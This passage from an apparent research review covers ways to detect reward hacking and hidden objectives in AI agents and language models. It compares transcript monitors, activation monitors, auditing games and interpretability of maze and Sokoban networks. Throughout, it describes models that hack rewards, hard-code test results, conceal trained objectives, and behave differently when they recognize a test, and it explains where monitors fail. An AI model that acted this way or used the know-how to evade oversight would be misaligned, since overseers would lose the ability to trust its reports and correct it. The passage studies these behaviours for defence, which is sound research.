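| Excessive caution | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Removing or penalizing the flagged features during further training also reduced hacking. On the synthetic reward, the gap between proxy and true reward fell from 1.86 to 0.41 with the best method, compared with 1.42 for an ordinary KL penalty. Unnecessary refusals fell from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for the KL penalty.

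The hacked examples give the method a good deal of information about what to look for, although Beigi and colleagues say in their results section that it finds these patterns without being told. They acknowledge among the limitations that someone has to know what hacking looks like in a given domain before collecting the examples. The inferred reward could still help a person recognize an unfamiliar hack by reading through the features with the largest contributions, but the detection scores do not measure that.

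### Detecting hacking in agent transcripts

For agents that use tools, the evidence is a long transcript of commands and outputs. *Hodoscope* (2026) comes closest to occupancy analysis. It summarizes raw actions as types of event, then points a person to surprising differences, without needing labeled examples of misbehavior. It notes that standard tests for a difference between two distributions produce a single number and do not show where the distributions differ. This limitation matters for the coding agents because the cheating agents and the honest agent were almost equally far from the reference agent.

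*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) also relies on comparison. A language model looks for hacks as anomalies within a cluster of coding transcripts, instead of judging each transcript alone. Leading models were much worse at detecting hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than hacks visible in the syntax. A summary of the tools and files an agent used would have the same weakness.

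*Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested how well a monitor can detect hacks from behavior alone. GPT-5.4 rated the suspiciousness of transcripts with and without the agent's written reasoning. The AUROC was 0.97 with the reasoning and 0.92 with only the commands and their outputs. The drop is larger at a practical threshold. When the monitor wrongly flagged 5 percent of legitimate runs, it caught 82 percent of hacks with the reasoning and 44 percent without it.

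*BenchShield* (2026) reports a far worse result for a monitor that was given the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome, but no records from the computer that ran and graded the task. The monitor was right only 36 percent of the time, missing 65 percent of hacks and flagging 62.5 percent of legitimate runs. The paper concludes that transcripts alone carry too little information. That may be part of the explanation, but random guessing would be right about half the time. The much lower score suggests that the monitor also applied a different definition of hacking from the one used to label the runs.

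The missing records do matter, because the reward often depends on things outside the transcript. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studies agents that carry out machine-learning research, a program computes the reward from the final condition of the agent's environment. An agent hacks if it gains reward by subverting this measurement instead of doing the task. Whether a command subverts the measurement can depend on how the grading program works, which the commands alone may not reveal. The paper's benchmark labels individual commands, so it can test whether a monitor finds the hack as well as whether it raises an alarm. (Monitors such as *hacktrace* (2026) read a network's internal activations instead, which the next section discusses.)

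*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes hacking easier to measure by building known hacks into the environment, so that a program can determine with certainty whether an agent used one. In occupancy terms, the designer adds a state that only a hacking agent enters and counts the visits. This gives an exact hacking rate for comparing models, but only for the hacks the designer included.

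## Behavioral evidence compared with mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior by its internal representations and computations. As a network turns an input, such as a picture of a maze, into an output, such as a move, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers look for activations that represent something recognizable, such as an object's location, and then change them to see whether the behavior changes as their explanation predicts.

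### The equal-behavior argument

The main argument for looking inside an agent has three premises:

1. Two agents with different internal aims can have the same occupancy on every input that testers try.
2. The two agents may still behave differently on inputs that nobody has tried.
3. An analyst who has only the occupancy from the tests has the same evidence about both agents.

State occupancy alone cannot show which of two aims an agent has if both lead it to the same states. In CoinRun, for example, an agent running to the end of the level looked the same as one seeking the coin until researchers moved the coin.

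Richer tests weaken the first premise. An environment in which two aims lead to different behavior can distinguish agents that earlier tests could not. But rare failures are hard to rule out because nobody can test every input. If n independent tests, drawn from the same conditions as real use, show no bad behavior, an analyst can be 95 percent confident that the rate of bad behavior in real use is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, this limit is about 0.03 percent, which still allows up to about 300,000 failures in a billion tasks.

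The argument does not show that interpretability would do better. If two networks with the same architecture respond differently to some input, their weights must differ. But a large network has billions of weights, and many differences between networks are unrelated to their aims. Whether researchers can find the differences that are related is an empirical question, and the most detailed answers so far come from small networks that play games.

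### Changing a maze network's target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

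Behavior alone revealed a good deal about this choice. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Using three distances, such as the distance from that square to the cheese, they predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the number of steps to it. This analysis did not establish how the network represented the cheese, or whether anyone could change its destination without retraining it or moving the cheese.

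About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 in which high activations marked the location of the cheese. To test this, they replaced the activations in those channels with ones from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the location of the cheese, along with some other information.

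They could also redirect the network by manually raising a single activation, out of 32,768 at that point in the network, which often sent it to the matching part of the maze. They scored each edit by the network's average probability of taking each step on the direct path to the new target. On 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the real cheese scored higher than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

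These edits are strong evidence that the channels help determine where the network goes, but weaker evidence that they represent a goal. Mini and colleagues also calculated how the presence of cheese changes the network's activations, and subtracted that change. The network then sought the cheese less, but it often behaved as if it could not see any cheese. Hiding the cheese from the network would lead to the same moves as removing its attraction to cheese. If the change simply represented the strength of a goal, adding it a second time should have made the network seek cheese more, but it did not.

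### Plans inside Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull the boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. DRC agents, which process each position several times before moving, play the game well and solve more levels if they have extra time before their first move. This looks like planning, but behavioral tests had not ruled out learned rules of thumb that happen to benefit from more processing.

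In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for plans in the activations of one such agent. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations. One probe predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, yet did far better than probes given the board itself. The agent's activations therefore contain information about its future moves.

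The predicted paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes a longer path replaced one that turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the agent was made to wait for five steps.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they also tested whether changing the paths represented in the activations changed the agent's behavior. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. During play, they changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also changed the activations by a similar amount in random directions. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each kind.

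| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random changes to the activations made the agent take the long route surprisingly often, though the success rate varied widely from one random set to the next. In these levels, disturbing the activations on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The box results in layer 3 are the most convincing, because random changes there almost never produced the long route.

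Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another DRC network in more detail and found that they could read its plan from individual channels without a probe. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as holding parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

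Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next move, comparing direct edits to the channels with edits based on earlier probes. For box movement, the direct edits worked 86.3 percent of the time and the probe-based edits 82.5 percent. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. The researchers conclude that the probes had also picked up channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict behavior well without reliably identifying what causes it.

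The agent prefers short routes because its plans grow only a few squares at a time. A short plan usually connects a box to a target first, and the network then suppresses the alternatives. An observer who saw only the agent's routes would naturally infer that it had learned the training reward's penalty of 0.1 per step, but the activations that represent a path do not weaken as the path gets longer.

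Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by starting the network with two unfinished plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7. The agent took the longer route when each plan needed two more squares, but took the shorter route when the longer plan needed three and the shorter one needed two. Its preference for short routes in this level therefore came from how quickly plans formed. Behavior in ordinary levels would rarely distinguish this from a preference for short routes themselves, because longer plans seldom have such a head start.

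Understanding the mechanism also helped researchers fix a failure. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards and failed on some much larger ones because the plan's activations faded with distance. Strengthening the connections that maintain the plan let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level. A record of visited squares would have shown that the agent got stuck, but not what to change.

### Auditing models with hidden objectives

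The Sokoban researchers already knew what the agent was supposed to do, but someone auditing a language model may not know what to look for. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and others try to identify it. Marks and co-authors ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit its reward and conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it.

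This result shows that auditors can uncover an objective a model has learned to conceal. But people cannot repeat the same audit once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to compare many tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and built 56 models for it to investigate.

Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. The auditor could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one additional tool. The auditor made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

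With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools were behavioral and used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts. The success rate rose to 58.0 percent when the audited model continued plain text outside the usual chat format, 53.2 percent when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6 percent when the tool supplied the opening words of the model's reply.

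Internal tools helped less. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. One tool altered activations to make a model more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have. The auditor wasted time on these false admissions, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

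These results don't show that activations contain less information than behavior. When no second model wrote prompts, the three best behavioral tools did no better than chat alone, so much of their advantage came from that model's help. Several of the internal tools collected activations on the same 50 general prompts, and a behavior that appears only in special circumstances might not affect those activations. For example, none of the internal tools helped to discover that one model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, but having that model write user messages revealed the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

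The auditor also failed to use some of the evidence it received. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features in the model's activations related to programming problems and their inputs and outputs, but the auditor still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Better auditors might use such evidence, as the auditor here was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the strongest models available in late 2026.

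In another case, the auditor used the two kinds of evidence together. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, whose regulation-related features suggested a topic to ask about. Two of the best behavioral tools led to success in 15 runs, so the internal evidence was useful but not necessary.

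### Monitoring activations for reward hacking

A monitor has an easier task than an auditor because it looks for a known kind of behavior. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained monitors for three language models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. Sparse autoencoders turned the activations in the last four layers into features, and a simple classifier learned to use these features to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifier's estimates over all the tokens in a response and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

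The researchers then tested the monitor on versions it had not seen, which were trained on mixtures of ordinary and hacking examples. They compared its alarms with GPT-4o's judgments of whether each answer was a hack. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught. A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
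|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The monitor clearly generalizes beyond the two versions it learned from. It is harder to judge how well it generalizes, because an F1 score depends on how common hacking is. If 80 percent of a model's responses were hacks, a monitor that flagged every response would score 0.89.

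Wilhelm and colleagues also conclude that activations can often reveal hacking while the output still looks harmless. These scores cannot support that conclusion, because GPT-4o labeled the hacks by reading the output. If the monitor correctly flagged a hack that GPT-4o missed, it would be counted as a false alarm. Testing the claim would require hacks confirmed another way, such as by using the environments with built-in hacks described earlier. The classifier may also have learned to recognize the style of the hacking examples instead of the hacking itself.

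When the models reasoned before answering, the probability of hacking estimated from their activations started high and fell in Llama, but rose toward the end in Qwen. A monitor that stopped a response early might therefore work on one model and fail on another.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues go further and call internal monitoring an "unmaskable diagnostic signal". No experiment discussed here tested a model that was trying to evade the monitor, so the claim is premature. They also argue that simple visit frequencies are inadequate for detecting hacking in language models, which is right for counts of raw text, because raw text almost never repeats. But they also recommend two behavioral methods: comparing groups of transcripts and measuring how far a model's actions diverge from a trusted baseline.

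### What internal explanations leave out

Even the Sokoban explanation is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They also do not know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change its plan. An incomplete explanation can predict most behavior and still miss the part of the agent that matters for safety, especially if that part is active only in rare situations.

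Studying a network's internals also requires access to its weights or activations, which outside auditors of commercial models often lack. They can still test behavior if they can choose the inputs. How much they can learn depends partly on how many different tasks they can give the agent.

### Recovering an agent's model of its environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent's choices can reveal what it has learned about its environment. The proof covers an agent that accepts goals as instructions and can fully observe its environment, which has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

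The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that an analyst can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.7 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.065 for an agent that succeeds as often as possible (δ = 0) and at most 0.092 for one that might succeed only half as often (δ = 0.5). Even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

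In the proof, an analyst offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose an action opens a door 70 percent of the time. The agent must commit at the start to one of two goals for the next 100 attempts, either that the door opens more than k times or that it opens at most k times. A competent agent will choose the first when k is small and the second when k is large. It should switch when k is near 70, so the analyst can estimate the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches, without trying the door.

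An agent's choices reveal much less about transition probabilities when the agent cares only about immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal any useful limit on a transition probability. If it prefers one action to another, we learn that the first is at least as likely to succeed, but either action's chance of success, taken alone, could still be anything from 0 to 1.

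The experiments used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training experience could handle longer goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. This held even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. A low average failure rate seems to be enough for the method to work in practice, at least in a small environment.

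The theorem gives good reason to think that behavior can reveal something about what is inside an agent. But it does not solve the problem of inferring aims, because the analyst has to know the agent's goal to interpret its choices. The method uses a known goal to infer the environment, and inverse reinforcement learning does the opposite. If an agent secretly pursued something other than its instructions, the recovered model could be wrong.

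The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, whereas the interventions in Sokoban tested whether the agent uses a model to plan. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might learn an accurate model but plan badly with it, in which case a probe could find knowledge that the agent's choices do not reveal.

### Studying an agent as a biologist would

Researchers can also learn much more by carefully observing an agent's behavior than from the reward curves they usually report. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) applied methods from the study of animals to agents in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid in which each agent could see only a 9-by-11 area around it. To survive, the agents had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food ran out in one place and returned later, so a successful agent had to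 remember where to look.

The agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, much as some insects do, and later returned directly to places where they had found food. To see what guided these choices, the researchers modeled which food site an agent would choose, starting 50 steps before each meal. Agents preferred sites they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and avoided those where they had met more predators. They showed no preference for food near water.

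Occupancy was one of the measures that showed how the agents learned. Early in training, they mostly stayed near the starting point. After about 20,000 updates, they abruptly began to travel much farther, make tools more often and balance food against water. The reward curve showed only part of this change. In another comparison, agents that could see only ahead of them ended with rewards similar to those of the standard agents, but they explored farther early on and searched some areas more densely.

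These results describe the agents' strategies well, but they are weaker evidence of aims. A preference for recently visited sites could mean that the agent values them more, or that it has forgotten the others. The researchers could test this by changing how much food an old site contains or by marking its location. They already knew the reward, too, so the study did not have to infer one. (The paper says that agents receive a positive reward only when health, food, water and energy are all high. Under its formula, two of the four are enough.)

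Simmons-Edler and colleagues could also use an agent's internal activations to estimate its position relative to its starting point up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. They interpret this as evidence of memory and planning. But they had also trained the agents to predict their current position, and without that extra objective the estimates were no better than chance. An agent's future position can also be predictable because it tends to keep walking in the same direction. Without edits like those in Sokoban, the result does not show that the agents use a plan.

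### Agents that recognize a test

An analyst who relies on any behavioral evidence assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in real use. This assumption can fail if the agent recognizes a test and behaves differently as a result. In state-occupancy analysis, the signs of a test are part of the state. If every test contains them, the analyst never observes what the agent does without them, and more tests of the same kind do not help.

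Suppose one agent cheats on 20 percent of real tasks and another on 5 percent, and neither cheats when it recognizes a test. If the first recognizes 95 percent of tests and the second recognizes 50 percent, the first will cheat on 1 percent of tests and the second on 2.5 percent. The first agent will look safer in testing because it recognizes more of the tests, even though it cheats more often on real tasks.

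*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models can often tell when someone is testing them, and that larger models are better at it. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. The problem is common enough to have its own benchmark, *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well frontier models recognize tests.

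Models that recognize a test do not always change their behavior. The same review cites a 2026 study by Knecht and co-authors in which reasoning models sometimes said they were being tested, but this had little effect on what they did. Another study it cites, by Nayan and co-authors, concludes that a model can be good at spotting tests without acting on what it notices, and that controlling this awareness is a separate ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes how models represent a test from whether they mention it. An analyst therefore cannot decide whether to trust a good result just from whether the model mentioned a test.

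Studying a model's activations can help measure how recognizing a test affects its behavior. In 2025, Hua and co-authors trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem on reasoning models that had not received such training. Telling the models that a scenario had no real consequences did not change how often they complied with harmful requests, but changing the activations associated with test awareness raised the rate of misbehavior by up to 20 percentage points.

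This method can mislead, because altering activations can create behavior that the model would not otherwise show. The honesty edits in AuditBench led models to report faults they did not have, and an edit meant to suppress test awareness might similarly weaken a model's refusals for reasons unrelated to test awareness. Hua and co-authors could check their result because they had decided how the model would behave outside tests. For an ordinary model, the best check is to compare the edited behavior with records of real use.

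### Combining the methods

Suppose the share of a coding agent's commands that change test files rises from 1 percent to 20 percent. Occupancy analysis can detect this shift across millions of commands, more than anyone has time to read, and show researchers where to look. The agent may be improving the tests, weakening them to earn more reward, or changing them because it has misunderstood which files belong to the task. The last possibility deserves attention because the model that walked onto an interruption tile did so after mistaking the tile for an item.

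The analyst can distinguish between these explanations by changing the environment so that a protected copy of the tests grades the agent's work, and telling the agent about it. An agent that weakens tests for reward should then stop, because weakening them no longer increases its reward, whereas an agent that has misunderstood the task should continue until someone explains which files to leave alone. If the agent stops, though, it may instead have done so because it noticed that someone was checking, and it may start again once the protected copy is gone.

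An analyst with access to the weights can test that explanation directly. If the agent stops only because it suspects a check, suppressing the activations that represent being tested should bring the changes back, while an unrelated edit of the same size should not. If the changes don't return, the explanation is less likely but not ruled out, because the coding agent may have other ways of recognizing a test, just as the maze network had ways of tracking cheese besides the 11 channels researchers found. The analyst could next remove the signs of a test from the environment and see whether the agent's occupancy shifts again.
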